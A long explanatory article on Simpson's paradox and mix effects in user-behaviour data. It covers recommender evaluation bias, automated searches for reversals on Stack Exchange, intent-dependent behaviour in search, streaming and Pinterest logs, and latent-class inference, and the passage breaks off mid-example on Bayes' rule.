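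The concern about exposure is still justified, but stratifying only partly addresses it, because the weights in the last step come from the log and still reflect what the old system showed. For Coat, leaving out the five high-propensity coats raised τ to 0.51, a much larger gain than stratifying gave. But leaving out the five high-propensity songs on Yahoo made the ranking worse when only the top five places counted, so this is not a general solution. Rating counts also don't show whether the system promoted a song or people looked for it because they liked it. *PUID* (2026) lists user intent among the hidden factors that can influence both what a system shows and how people respond.

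More recent work suggests the problem remains unsolved. In *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems*, Parajuli, Vaez Barenji and Ekstrand (2026) ranked 97 model configurations on MovieLens in the ordinary way and compared the rankings with one based on 51 users who had said how much they wanted to watch each of a wider selection of films. Even the best ordinary design reached a τ of only 0.29 for top-ten lists and 0.43 for top-hundred lists. Sampling the films to be ranked in proportion to their popularity, previously proposed as a way to reduce bias, helped only slightly with the top-ten lists. The exact figures are uncertain with so few users, but the agreement is clearly weak.

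Exposure can also change averages a lot without changing rankings much. In *When Category Means Move*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) used data from a short-video app that sometimes replaced a recommended video with a random one. They compared ordinary recommendations with random ones for the same 12,472 users and 5,486 videos. The average watch ratio, the share of a video that people watched, was 0.34 for ordinary recommendations and 0.13 for random ones. Yet video categories ranked similarly in both cases, with a correlation of 0.78, and seven of the top ten were the same.

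Zhang and colleagues attribute 73% of the average gap between category figures to differences within the same videos and 27% to how often the app showed each video. Once they remove the overall difference in level, the second part accounts for about half of what remains. The within-video part is not an effect of the videos themselves and probably contains another mix effect, in which each video has a different audience, because an ordinary recommendation goes to someone the system predicts will watch.

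The random videos can also be used to correct ordinary data. Zhang and colleagues used random recommendations from late April 2022 to estimate a correction for each category, then applied it to ordinary data from early May. The average error was 0.025, compared with 0.053 when they used a single correction for all categories. This is a good reason to show a small number of random recommendations, although people will watch less of them.

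### What randomisation cannot repair

Random assignment makes groups comparable at the start of an experiment, but a new version can then change which segment a user falls into. Spotify gives an example in which a new version raises conversion from 3% to 4% on mobile and from 8% to 9% on desktop, but also raises the share of mobile users from 50% to 70%. Overall conversion is 5.5% with both versions.

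Conversion rates can rise on both devices without the new version making anyone more likely to convert. Suppose it only leads 20% of all users to switch from desktop to mobile, and these users have a 6.5% chance of converting on either device. As in the Will Rogers phenomenon, their move raises both averages, to 4% on mobile and 9% on desktop, the same rates as in Spotify's example. The increases therefore don't show that the new version works on both devices and that the pooled figure hides its success.

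Device is a mediator here, so splitting by it does not give the total effect of the new version. The pooled comparison does, provided that the share of users assigned to each version stayed constant. Looking only at users who reached the checkout can mislead in a similar way, because the new version may have changed who gets that far. In a post summarised by Plushcap, the software company GrowthBook recommends measuring outcomes for everyone assigned to a version and using only segments fixed before launch.

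Intent on arrival would be a suitable way to segment users. If it isn't recorded, however, an average effect of zero could hide a gain among people who came to buy and a loss among those who were browsing, even in a well-run experiment.

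## Searching data for hidden reversals

In most of the cases so far, someone already suspected which grouping mattered. A site may record dozens of attributes for each user, and a program can try grouping users by each one.

### The pair search

The search that Alipourfard and colleagues ran on Stack Exchange works like this:

1. Fit a trend in the outcome against one variable, using all the data. For a yes-or-no outcome such as acceptance, the trend is a logistic regression, an S-shaped curve that rises or falls throughout. Record +1 if it rises and −1 if it falls. Record 0 if it is not statistically significant, meaning that data with no real trend would produce one at least this strong more than 5% of the time.
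2. Take a second variable and sort the data into bins by its value.
3. Fit the trend again inside each bin and record its sign in the same way.
4. Average the signs from the bins. If the average has a different sign from the pooled trend, flag the pair.
5. Repeat for every pair of variables, in both orders.

With eleven variables there are 11 × 10 = 110 pairs, and the program flagged seven:

| Trend in acceptance against | Grouped by |
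|---|---|
| Tenure | Number of past answers |
| Rank by tenure | Number of past answers |
| Number of past answers | Reputation |
| Answer's position in the session | Reputation |
| Session length | Reputation |
| Answer's position in the session | Session length |
| Time since previous answer | Answer's position in the session |

A flagged pair need not be a reversal in the sense used here, because the bins don't all have to agree. Alipourfard and colleagues considered that requirement too strict for noisy human data. But their rule can be very lenient. If nine bins show no significant trend and the tenth falls, the average is −0.1, and the program treats the groups as falling. In a small dataset, a trend could rise in every bin but reach significance in none, and the program would wrongly report that it had disappeared. With millions of answers, even a negligible slope can be significant,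 and the program counts it as much as a steep one.

The last pair in the table is doubtful. Among first answers in a session, acceptance falls as the time since the user's previous answer grows, while among later answers it rises. Alipourfard and colleagues present this as a success for their method because an ordinary regression on both variables misses it. But first answers are defined as those that follow a gap of more than 100 minutes, so grouping by position also splits the data at 100 minutes. Acceptance may rise with gaps of up to 100 minutes and fall after that. A single trend line can't show that change of direction, even if there is no mix effect.

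The choice of bins matters too. The first version used bins of fixed size. In a follow-up paper, *Using Simpson's Paradox to Discover Interesting Patterns in Behavioral Data* (2018), Alipourfard, Fennell and Lerman chose bins that made the outcome vary as little as possible within each group. This should make the groups more uniform, but it also gives the program another way to fit noise. They also searched data from the learning platforms Khan Academy and Duolingo.

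### Past answers and reputation

In one newly found reversal, the more answers a user has already written, the more likely the asker is to accept their next one. Among users with the same reputation, however, those who have written more answers do worse, except at very high reputations, where more past answers still go with higher acceptance.

It would be easy to conclude that writing answers makes people worse at it. But users earn reputation partly by answering, which makes it a questionable variable to hold fixed:

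Past answers → Reputation ← Ability → Acceptance

Suppose a site has two kinds of user, and nobody's ability changes. Askers accept 40% of the skilled users' answers and 25% of the ordinary users' answers. Skilled users earn an average of 10 points per answer and ordinary users 5, so skilled users reach 1,000 points after about 100 answers and ordinary users after about 200. Among users with 1,000 points, those with more answers are therefore the ordinary users, who have the lower acceptance rate. If ordinary users also tend to give up sooner, the acceptance rate across all users rises with the number of answers. So both of the trends on Stack Exchange could appear on a site where experience has no effect.

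Alipourfard and colleagues mostly read the result this way, suggesting that people who reach a given reputation with fewer answers are better at answering. They go further and claim that prolific users have no better chance of acceptance than others. That is false of the pooled data, and the grouped data can't show whether practice helps. Comparing each user's early answers with their later ones would be a better test, though it could still be biased by which users stay long enough to write later ones.

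The reversal led to a useful predictor, the reputation rate, which is a user's reputation divided by their number of past answers. Acceptance rises steeply with this rate, and the curve is nearly the same for users with anything from one point of reputation to 100,000. This also explains the reversal, because if acceptance depends on the rate, then among users with the same reputation, those with more past answers must have lower acceptance. The rate's success is not very surprising, since it largely reflects how well a user's earlier answers were received, but it is no less useful for predicting whether the next one will be accepted.

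Reputation also adds up different things. Users gain points when others vote for their questions as well as their answers, so someone with few answers and a high score may be good at asking questions. Dong and colleagues use invented data to show how a total can mislead. In their example, patients with high and low total cholesterol have the same rate of heart disease, 50%. Among patients with similar levels of HDL, the "good" cholesterol, the rate is 4.4 percentage points higher for those with high total cholesterol. Total cholesterol combines two substances with opposite effects, so it has no single effect to estimate, even without a confounder. Points from questions and points from answers may not have opposite effects, but there is little reason to expect them to have the same one.

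Three of the seven flagged pairs use reputation as the grouping variable, so these doubts apply to nearly half of the list.

### The shuffle test

Lerman proposes a simpler check for whether a mix of different users could be producing an observed trend. The analyst shuffles the data to break any link between the outcome and the variable of interest, then looks for the trend again. If the trend persists in the pooled shuffled data but disappears when those data are split into groups, Simpson's paradox may be present.

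Her example comes from a study of whether budgets limit what people buy online. If they do, someone who has just bought something should have to wait before making another large purchase. The pooled data seemed to support this, because people spent a larger fraction of their budget on a purchase when more time had passed since their last one. But the trend remained after the researchers randomly swapped the prices of users' purchases.

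Suppose that frequent buyers shop every week and spend about $10 each time, while occasional buyers shop every two months and spend about $40. Shuffling the prices within each person's purchases destroys any link between that person's waiting times and prices. But purchases after a short wait still average $10 and those after a long wait $40, because different people make them. Part of this pattern may be automatic when price is measured as a fraction of the person's budget. If the budget is everything a person spends in the period, someone with 20 purchases spends an average of 5% of it on each, and someone with five spends 20%.

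Lerman then looked only at people who had made exactly five purchases. In this group, the trend appeared in the real data but not in the shuffled data. She considers this unbiased support for the budget explanation. The restriction to five purchases does rule out differences in how often people shop as the cause. But people may also take longer to choose something expensive, which would produce the same trend however much money they had.

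This example contains no reversal, since the trend is positive both in the pooled data and in the group. The test is useful here because it shows that the pooled trend would have appeared even if nobody's budget mattered.

Trends within a session can be tested by shuffling the data in two ways. One keeps a user's actions in order but shuffles the time intervals between them, which changes where sessions begin and end. The other keeps the sessions but shuffles the order of actions within them. With the first method, the pooled rise in acceptance on Stack Exchange remained, but the declines among sessions of equal length largely disappeared. The declines in comment quality on Reddit also mostly disappeared in randomised data.

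These results show that much of the pooled rise comes from differences between users. Lerman also takes them as confirmation that analysts should group sessions by length, but they don't show that the declines come from individuals getting worse, because shuffling removes a decline whether fatigue or a stopping rule caused it. If users quit at their first failure, for example, the failure always comes last. Shuffling the order of a three-action session puts the failure in each position equally often, so the success rate becomes two thirds throughout. Shuffling the intervals between actions also removes the decline, because the breaks between sessions no longer follow the failures.

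### The De-paradox Tree

The pair search and the shuffle test look for patterns without using causal reasoning. Teng and Lin (2026) try to build it into the search in *De-paradox Tree*. Their program takes a treatment (a supposed cause that each person either receives or doesn't), an outcome and a list of other variables, and divides people into groups in two stages.

The first stage ignores the outcome. It tries splitting people at every value of every variable and keeps the split that makes treated and untreated people most alike within the two halves. It then splits each half again, until the groups become too small or the tree reaches a set depth. The program measures how different the treated and untreated are with a kernel distance, which it calculates from a score for how similar any two people are:

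Distance = (average similarity between two treated people) + (average similarity between two untreated people) − 2 × (average similarity between a treated and an untreated person)

With a suitable score, the distance is zero only if the two groups have the same distribution of characteristics. It can detect differences that a comparison of averages can miss, such as treated people being mostly either young and poor or old and rich.

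The second stage searches each balanced group for people on whom the treatment has opposite effects. It tests whether treating only some members would give a better expected outcome than treating all or none of them. Since nobody can observe what an untreated person would have done with the treatment, the program estimates it from two models, one of the outcome and one of who gets treated. The estimate is sound if either model is correct. Balancing comes first because an imbalance could otherwise be mistaken for a difference in effects.

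The method assumes that the data include every confounder, that every kind of person had some chance of being treated and some chance of not being treated, and that one person's treatment doesn't affect another's outcome. The user must also leave colliders off the list of variables, because the program can't identify them. If an analyst included a collider such as reputation, the program could split the data by it.

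Teng and Lin compared their program with earlier methods that build decision trees. In simulations with 2,000 people each, their program produced the smallest trees and the best-balanced groups, and made the fewest mistakes about whom to treat. LinearDML, one of the other methods, estimated the size of the effects more accurately, but its groups were less balanced.

They also altered data from an experiment in Michigan, in which some households had received a letter urging them to vote. They made receiving the letter depend on age and household size, and its effect depend on past voting and the share of women in the household. When these patterns were medium or strong, the program split the data by all four variables, while a combination of two earlier methods missed some of them. When the patterns were weak, the program missed both confounders, age and household size. An analyst therefore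 can't tell from the tree alone whether confounding is absent or too weak for the program to find.

On the version with the strongest patterns, the later form of the pair search found only one pair, in which the link between turnout in 2000 and turnout in 2006 reversed when the data were grouped by household size. It missed the patterns that Teng and Lin had added. The comparison is a little unfair, because the pair search looks for trends that change direction and was not designed to estimate the effect of a letter.

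The results on real data are less convincing. In a study of 185 job trainees and 429 other people, the trainees earned slightly less afterwards than the others, but the estimated effect of training was positive in all three groups that the software found. Teng and Lin conclude that training seems to help everyone. But the 95% confidence intervals for all three groups and for the overall effect include zero, so the data are consistent with no reversal and even with no effect.

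Their other example comes from an optional learning tool for Python programming. Overall, students who studied more code examples did no better in quizzes. Among the 138 students with low scores on their first three quiz tasks, those who studied more examples did better, and the association was strongest for the 59 who worked through the examples slowly. Speed has the same weakness as reputation, though. It is averaged over the examples a student studied, and studying more examples, the supposed cause, may well change how fast the student reads. The program also chose the groups because the effects seemed to differ between them, so the differences may be smaller among new students.

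The program is hard to use on large sites because it compares every person with every other, which for a million users means a table of a trillion entries. Teng and Lin say one computer can handle at most tens of thousands of people, unless the analyst takes a sample or uses an approximation. They also warn that a slight change in the data can produce a different tree.

### How often reversals occur by chance

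In 2009 the statisticians Pavlides and Perlman asked how common reversals are among all possible tables. They considered tables with three yes-or-no variables, such as reading, purchase and purpose, which sort people into eight cells. *Association and Simpson conversion in 2 × 2 × 2 contingency tables* (2018) recounts their finding that the chance of a reversal is exactly 1 in 60, or about 1.7%, if every possible set of shares across the eight cells is equally likely. They also ran simulations that favoured either lopsided or even tables, according to Nehmiz's *A Bayes view on Simpson's paradox* (2016).

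This figure is of little help to someone searching a behaviour log, for two reasons. First, a program checks many tables. If it checked 110 independent, random tables, it would find 1.8 reversals on average and have an 84% chance of finding at least one. Second, the columns of a log are not random. Tenure, reputation and the number of past answers all increase as a user spends time on the site, so the grouping variable is nearly always related to the predictor, which is the first condition for a reversal.

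Where variables are less closely related, reversals can be much rarer than 1 in 60. Downey (2021, *In Search Of*) searched the General Social Survey, a long-running American opinion survey. He tested about 83,500 combinations of two survey questions and a grouping variable, such as age or religion, and found 19 reversals, or one in 4,400. Most looked like noise. In one of the few convincing cases, support for a gun law fell with prayer among both men and women, but rose with prayer overall because women prayed more and supported the law more.

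Downey was surprised not to find more reversals. He had reasoned that if two variables are unrelated, each group's trend is equally likely to rise or fall, so with three groups, all three trends will oppose the pooled trend one time in eight. This assumes that the pooled trend is independent of the group trends, which is roughly true only if the mix effect is large enough to determine the pooled trend's sign by itself. When the mix effect is small, the pooled trend follows the group trends, and a reversal is very unlikely.

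Small groups make accidental mix effects more likely. Dong and colleagues calculate this for two bags of marbles, one with 800 marbles, of which 25% are big, and the other with 400, of which 75% are big. If size and bag were unrelated, a gap of 50 percentage points or more would occur less than once in a million times. With 8 marbles in one bag and 4 in the other, and 5 big ones in total, a gap at least that large in either direction would occur 22% of the time. A search that divides users by country, device and month will soon reach groups that small.

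The pair search ignores trends that are not significant, which partly protects it from false positives. But if a split creates ten bins with no real trend in any of them, there is still about a 36% chance that false positives will make the average positive or negative instead of zero. In half of those cases, the sign will be the opposite of the pooled trend's, so a trend that only disappears within the bins will look like one that reverses.

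The number of groupings also grows very quickly with the number of variables. With ten yes-or-no variables, an analyst can define a population by requiring yes, requiring no or accepting either for each one, which gives 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possibilities. Many of these contain the same people. Yang, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Non-Redundant Simpson's Paradox from Multidimensional Data*, found that 20–48% of the reversals in real datasets were redundant. Reversals are redundant when two labels pick out the same people, two variables divide them in the same way, or two outcomes show the same pattern. One of their examples, a table with only seven records, contains eight versions of a single paradox. The first two pairs on the Stack Exchange list are also nearly duplicates, since a user's rank by tenure is tenure on a different scale.

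Researchers disagree about whether such searches are worthwhile. Alipourfard and colleagues argue that a reversal points to groups that behave differently, and that trends within those groups are more likely to describe individuals. Downey thinks the reversals he found taught him nothing useful about the world, and are mostly a sign that someone is looking at the data in a way that doesn't fit the question. The reputation rate is a fair counterexample to Downey's view, though interpreting it required understanding how users earn points. A search also covers only the variables a site has recorded, so finding no reversals doesn't mean the pooled trend is reliable.

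The best protection against false finds is to search for reversals in one half of the users and test any that turn up on the other half, using the same bins. A reversal that came from noise will usually fail this test. The reversal involving reputation would almost certainly pass, because it follows from how the site awards points, but an analyst would still have to work out what it means.

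## When the same behaviour serves different intents

A program that searches recorded variables can't group users by an unrecorded intent. This matters because the same action often means different things depending on what the user wanted. Someone who plays four trailers on a video site and leaves may have found nothing worth watching, or may have been choosing a film for the family to see that evening. A searcher who clicks on no results may have given up, or may have read the answer on the results page.

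Differences like these need not produce a reversal. Suppose that people exploring a topic succeed in 70% of sessions with few searches and 80% of sessions with many, while people looking for a specific fact succeed in 50% and 35% respectively. If half of the sessions at both search levels are exploratory, the pooled success rates are 60% and 57.5%, so extra searching looks slightly bad. If 70% are exploratory, the rates are 64% and 66.5%, so it looks slightly good. The mix effect is zero in both cases. This is effect modification, not a reversal, because the two groups trend in opposite directions and the pooled trend can't oppose both.

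### More searches from worse results

A fault in an experiment on Bing gave some users very poor search results. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) reports that searches per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. People had to search again to find what they wanted, and they clicked on more advertisements because the ordinary results had become less relevant. Bing's managers judged progress by its share of all searches and its revenue, so the fault looked like a success.

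To see what went wrong, the researchers split the number of searches into three factors:

Searches per month = users per month × sessions per user × searches per session

Total searches equal the number of users times sessions per user times searches per session. The design of an experiment fixes the number of users. Sessions per user should rise if satisfied people come back more often. Searches per session are ambiguous, because a rise may mean that people need more attempts and a fall may mean that they are giving up. For example, if sessions per user fell by 2% and searches per session rose by 12.5%, total searches would rise by about 10% even though people were coming back less.

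Kohavi and colleagues recommend sessions per user as the main measure, though they would prefer to count tasks if they had a good way to identify them. Sessions per user is less ambiguous than the number of searches, but it is still imperfect. Bing starts a new session after 30 minutes without activity, so someone who gives up in frustration and tries again an hour later also adds a session.

This isn't Simpson's paradox. The experiment assigned users at random, so the increases were real effects of the fault, and the paper doesn't split them by intent. The mistake would have been to treat more searching as a sign of satisfaction.

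### Struggling and exploring

In *Struggling or Exploring?*, Hassan, White and colleagues (2014) tried to separate long search sessions in which users were exploring from those in which they were struggling. They took Bing logs from March 2013, kept sessions with at least three different queries on one subject, and had paid judges examine 3,000 of them. The judges, who saw every query, click and time, labelled 40% of the sessions as exploring, 36% as struggling and 23% as exploring with some struggle.

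Exploring sessions averaged 4.50 queries and struggling sessions 4.36, a difference that was not statistically significant. The content of the queries distinguished the two groups better, as people who were struggling kept rewording their first query, while people who were exploring moved away from it. Judges considered more than 75% of the exploring sessions successful, compared with less than half of the struggling ones.

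Time spent on clicked pages rose over the course of struggling sessions, but it fell when the researchers left out the last query. The last query produces the rise, much as the last round did in the Axon game data, because people who find what they want tend to stay on the page and stop searching. The rise therefore may not mean that the results were getting better during the session.

Hassan and colleagues argue that repeated related queries are a sign of trouble when people are struggling and of engagement when they are exploring. If so, this is effect modification with opposite signs. Their evidence is indirect, because they don't report how the number of queries relates to success within each type of session. A model that predicted success from the sequence of queries and clicks was right for 70.8% of sessions. Adding the session type predicted by a second model raised this to 74.1%,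 and adding the judges' label raised it to 76.8%.

Part of that gain may be circular, because judges saw how a session went before deciding whether it was a struggle, and they judged its success from the same record. Users also don't arrive intending to struggle. Two people may want the same tax form, and the one who gets poor results struggles. Grouping sessions by whether the user struggled therefore partly groups them by how well the search engine performed.

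Extra queries are still ambiguous when we count only struggling searches. Odijk, White and colleagues (2015), in *Struggling and Success in Web Search*, examined nearly 7.5 million Bing tasks in which the first two queries led to no clicks or only to clicks that lasted under ten seconds. About 40% ended in success, defined as a final click followed by at least 30 seconds without activity, and these tasks were slightly shorter than the failures. But they also cite an experiment with assigned tasks in which more successful searchers issued more queries. Both findings can be true, because hard tasks take more queries and persistent people are willing to make them.

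### Asking users of music and video services

Another approach is to ask people what they want and compare their answers with the log. *User Intents and Satisfaction with Slate Recommendations* (Lalmas and Mehrotra, 2021) summarises a 2019 study in which Rishabh Mehrotra and colleagues did this at Spotify, whose home page shows rows of recommended music. The researchers used interviews, an in-app survey and automatic grouping of the answers to identify eight intents, such as finding background music or getting quickly to saved songs. They then tested how well activity predicts satisfaction, using 200,000 judgements from 116,000 users.

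The first of three models used a single set of weights for actions such as scrolling, and added intent as one more variable. It did little better than chance. The second fitted separate weights for each intent and did much better. The third also allowed for differences between intents but shared information across them, and its accuracy was more than 20% above the first model's.

The first model added intent as a variable, which should have been enough if intent only raised or lowered average satisfaction. Its failure and the second model's success suggest that the relationship between an action and satisfaction depends on intent. For example, the time a user took to succeed was among the most informative signals for people who wanted their saved music quickly, but was not informative for those who wanted music in the background.

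That is effect modification, but the sign does not necessarily change. Lalmas and Mehrotra suggest that scrolling is bad when someone wants music at once and good when they want to browse. They give this as an illustration, and their summary reports only how much each signal matters, not its direction.

In *Intent-Satisfaction Modeling* (2023), Bénédict, Odijk and de Rijke repeated the study on Videoland, a Dutch video service with just over a million users. Between November 2021 and January 2022, they surveyed people who had been on the home page for seven seconds, and 2,632 answered questions about both satisfaction and intent. The researchers classed eight intents as either decisive, such as finding a specific title, or explorative, such as looking for something new.

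For three of the four decisive intents, people who searched more were less satisfied. The results for explorative intents were mixed. People looking for a genre were dissatisfied if they had to search, but happy to spend time reading descriptions of series. The paper gives no overall trend for searching to compare with these results, so it doesn't show a reversal. Users could choose several intents, and chose 2.18 on average, but dividing a pooled difference into a within-group effect and a mix effect requires each session to belong to exactly one group.

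Knowing users' intent improved predictions much less than it did at Spotify. Models told satisfied users from the rest with 81% accuracy with or without intent, and the simple models did so by classifying almost everyone as satisfied. Intent raised accuracy from 87% to 92% when the task was to identify the most dissatisfied users. But judging by the paper's figures, only about 6% of respondents were in that group, so a model that never placed anyone in it would have been right about 94% of the time. A score that balances missed cases against false alarms rose only from 0.19 to 0.21, with a margin of about 0.1 either way.

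Bénédict and colleagues suggest that their smaller dataset and more cautious methods may explain the weaker effects. The timing of the survey could also matter. Spotify's survey appeared when people returned to the home page, whereas many people at Videoland answered before they had done much. Dissatisfied people at Videoland may therefore have searched more after the survey, rather than becoming dissatisfied because they had to search.

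Surveys can also change what people do. Users who reached the question about intent bookmarked 0.09 items per session, compared with 0.03 across all sessions. The researchers suspect that the survey's mention of the watchlist led some users to discover it, or that people who already used it were more willing to answer. Only 3% of those invited responded, versus 4.5% at Spotify.

### Stated goals on Pinterest

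Long visits, like repeated searches, can serve different intents. In *Predicting Intent Using Activity Logs*, Cheng, Lo and Leskovec (2017) surveyed 5,933 users of Pinterest, a site where people collect images and ideas, and matched their answers to their activity. At the start of a visit in July 2016, each person rated how specific their goal was from 1 to 7. Most people chose one end of the scale or the other, with 31% choosing 1 and 29% choosing 7.

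About 48% of people with a specific goal (5 or more) stayed for more than half an hour, compared with 42% of those without one (3 or less). But the people with a specific goal were less likely to return on the third day (50% against 56%). A manager who took long visits as a sign of loyalty would therefore be wrong about which group came back more.

Both conditions for a reversal could hold here, because goals are related to both visit length and returning. But the mix effect would be small. If the two groups are equally large, people with specific goals make up about 53% of long visits and 47% of shorter ones. If their return rate is 6 points lower than the other group's at every visit length, the mix effect is 6% of 6 points, or about 0.4 points. It could reverse the trend only if long visits raised the return rate within each group by less than 0.4 points.

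Cheng and colleagues compare people with different intents but don't report how visit length relates to returning within each group. They do find effect modification by topic. People with specific goals searched more often than others for both topics, about twice as often when interested in do-it-yourself projects and more than three times as often when interested in entertainment.

Studies of other services have found similar differences between intents. Su, He and colleagues (2018), in *User Intent, Behaviour, and Perceived Satisfaction in Product Search*, separate shoppers who want a particular item from those who are deciding between items or exploring. *Why People Search for Images using Web Search Engines* (2017) also distinguishes three intents, which differ in how soon people click and how they change their queries. None of these studies of search, streaming and Pinterest reports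 a reversal within every intent. Most show only that behaviour differs between intents, and the best evidence beyond that is for effect modification.

### How analysts recover an unrecorded intent

Asking users is the most direct way to learn their intent, but few respond, and those who do may differ from those who don't. In a Pinterest survey, respondents had used the site for longer and saved more items than people who dismissed the survey. An answer given on arrival also can't show whether the user's intent changed later.

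Judges can label many more sessions than a survey can reach, but they have to guess what the searchers were experiencing. The judges who labelled Bing sessions agreed moderately well, scoring 0.59 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Hassan and colleagues warn that a program trained on such labels may learn what mattered to the judges rather than what the searchers experienced.

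Once an analyst has some labels or survey answers, a program can predict intent for everyone else. White, Bennett and Dumais (2010) note in *Predicting Short-term Interests Using Activity-Based Search Contexts* that a single query offers limited information about intent and that earlier queries and page visits add more. On Pinterest, a model using two minutes of activity ranked a random user with a specific goal above a random user without one 76% of the time. On Bing, a model using the whole session matched the judges' labels for 82% of sessions, compared with 64% for always choosing the more common label.

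Such accuracy may be useful for choosing what to show people, but it may not remove a mix effect. In the shop example, if the labels were right for a random 80% of visitors, review readers would buy less often than non-readers in both labelled groups (50% against 65%, and 15% against 33%). They buy more often in both real groups, but the wrong labels leave each labelled group with a mix of intents.

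Services can also avoid guessing a user's intent by showing several lists of recommendations, each for a different possible intent. According to *A Survey on Intent-aware Recommender Systems* (2024), companies such as Netflix and Amazon commonly do this on the first page.

### A two-class mixture

Without survey answers or labels, an analyst can try to infer groups from behaviour. A latent-class model assumes that each session belongs to one of a few hidden classes, and that all sessions in a class have the same chance of producing a given signal. It usually also assumes that the signals are independent within a class, so any association between them comes from the mix of classes.

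Suppose a site records whether each of 1,000 visitors searched and whether they stayed for more than ten minutes. It finds that 340 did both, 160 only searched, 160 only stayed and 340 did neither. Let π be the share of class A. Let a₁ and a₂ be the chances that someone in class A searches and stays, and b₁ and b₂ the same chances in class B. The model then predicts

P(both) = π·a₁·a₂ + (1 − π)·b₁·b₂

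and similar formulas for the other three combinations. A common way to fit it is to

1. guess the class shares and the chances,
2. use them to calculate the probability that each session belongs to class A,
3. recalculate the shares and chances, counting each session partly in A and partly in B according to that probability, and
4. repeat the last two steps until the numbers stop changing.

In step 2, if half of the sessions are in class A, and searches and long stays each occur in 80% of class A sessions and 20% of class B sessions, then 8% of all sessions (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.2) are in class A and include a search but no long stay. Another 8% are in class B and show the same behaviour, so a session with a search but no long stay is equally likely to belong to either class.

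These numbers reproduce the site's four counts exactly, but so do many others:

| Share in class A | Class A: search, stay | Class B: search, stay | Chance that a visitor who only searched is in A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80%, 80% | 20%, 20% | 50% |
| 50% | 95%, 70% | 5%, 30% | 89% |
| 50% | 70%, 95% | 30%, 5% | 11% |
| 36% | 90%, 90% | 27.5%, 27.5% | 20% |

The model has five unknown numbers, but the four counts give only three independent facts because they must add up to 1,000. Recording the same two signals for more visitors would not help. A third signal would give seven unknowns and seven independent facts, which usually leaves one solution, except that the labels of the two classes could be swapped. A fourth would give nine unknowns and fifteen independent facts, so the analyst could also check whether the model fits.

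Even a model that fits well assumes that signals are independent within each class. A longer visit leaves more time to search, so visit length and searching are probably related among people with the same intent. The program may then add a class to explain that relationship, although no further intent exists. An analyst who uses both an action and a purchase as signals also can't use the model to test whether the action affects purchases within a class, because the model assumes they are unrelated there.

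Bandari, Xiang and Leskovec (2017), in *Categorizing User Sessions at Pinterest*, discover classes of session automatically from event logs. These classes describe behaviour, and naming them after intents is a separate step. Such a method cannot separate two people who do the same things for different reasons.

### Intents written by language models

More recent work uses language models to describe possible intents in words. *SESSIONINTENTBENCH* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) started with 10,905 Amazon shopping sessions. For each product a shopper viewed, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini generated descriptions of what the shopper might want, such as a cheaper pair of plain white shoes. Each of the first few products led to several descriptions, and each description branched again, producing more than 1.1 million possible sequences of intent.

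Paid annotators then judged a sample of these sequences, for example by rating how well a proposed intent matched the next product. Nobody asked the shoppers what they intended, so the labels show only what seems plausible to other people, and several incompatible intents may seem plausible for the same three clicks. The paper acknowledges that people may click out of curiosity or because of how the site presents a product, and that GPT-4o-mini may have introduced its own bias.

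On three of the four tasks, always giving the most common answer scored higher than every language model tested. The models were from around 2024, such as GPT-4o, so the scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. The scores may also reflect problems with the labels. Reviewers examined a sample of 200 errors by GPT-4o and attributed 24% to a mismatch between the annotation and the task. A stronger model might agree with the annotators more often, but that would not show that either was right about the shoppers.

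Companies also build inferred intent into their products. To improve recommendations, Netflix's *FM-Intent* predicts the intent behind a session from recent and long-term behaviour. Pinterest now groups activity into "journeys" that combine an interest, an intent and a context, and Social Media Today reports that this raised the click rate on Pinterest's emails by 88%. Such a gain is good evidence that the groupings are useful, but weaker evidence that they describe what people want, because the new system also draws on more of each person's activity, which could improve recommendations by itself.

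### Groupings made to order

An analyst who may invent hidden groups after seeing the results can explain almost anything. Suppose 60 of 100 people who took some action made a purchase, compared with 40 of 100 who didn't take it. The same 200 people can be divided in several ways:

| Grouping | First group: action v no action | Second group: action v no action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58 of 60 (97%) v 30 of 30 (100%) | 2 of 40 (5%) v 10 of 70 (14%) |
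| 2 | 48 of 60 (80%) v 16 of 20 (80%) | 12 of 40 (30%) v 24 of 80 (30%) |
| 3 | 30 of 30 (100%) v 40 of 70 (57%) | 30 of 70 (43%) v 0 of 30 (0%) |

In the first grouping, people who took the action buy less often in both groups, which fully reverses the pooled result. The second grouping removes the association, and the third raises it from 20 points in the pooled data to 43 in each group. All three groupings match the pooled figures exactly.

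The grouping into the first two groups works because it nearly matches the outcome. Of the 90 people in the first group, 88 made a purchase, compared with 12 of the 110 in the second. The analyst also can't place the 201st visitor without waiting to see whether they buy. This makes it hard to justify calling the groups "serious buyers" and "browsers", or explaining that serious buyers are more likely to take the action but that it puts some of them off.

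### Evidence for a proposed intent

The best protection is to measure intent before the action and the outcome. A shop could ask a random sample of visitors on arrival why they came. Comparing everyone it asked with everyone it didn't would show whether the question itself changed behaviour, as may have happened with Videoland's watchlist. To check whether the people who answered are typical, the shop would also need to compare their earlier activity with that of people who ignored the question.

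If visitors can't be asked about their intent, judges or programs should classify them using only what happened before the action. The analyst should fix the classification rule before looking at purchases, then apply it to new visitors. If the grouping still separates buyers from non-buyers, it reflects a real difference between them, though that difference could be income or experience with the site rather than intent.

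To tell these apart, the shop needs a prediction that follows from the proposed intent and not from the alternatives. Visitors who came for a particular desk should search for it by name and ignore recommendations for lamps, whatever their income. The shop could also run an experiment, moving the search box to the top of the page for a random half of visitors. If the classification is right, the change should help people who came for a particular item more than those who are browsing.

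## What group figures say about one person's goal

Even a reliable grouping by intent gives an analyst figures only about groups, but a site's operators often want to know what one visitor is trying to do. Suppose every visitor to a travel site is either planning a long trip or booking a single night. A visitor opens the pricing page, and the operators want to know whether this makes it more likely that the visitor is planning a long trip.

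### Bayes' rule in odds form

The odds of a long trip are its probability divided by the probability of a one-night stay. Bayes' rule gives the new odds after an observation:

Odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. Here, a ratio above 1 favours the long trip and one below 1 favours the single night. Suppose trip planners take some action three times as often as one-night bookers. If the two goals are equally common, observing that action moves the odds of a long trip from 1:1 to 3:1, a 75% chance. If only one visitor in ten is planning a long trip, the same action moves the odds from 1:9 to 3:9, a 25% chance.

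Now suppose the site has asked about the goals behind 2,000 past visits, half by trip planners. Trip planners made 80% of their visits on weekdays, compared with 20% for one-night bookers.

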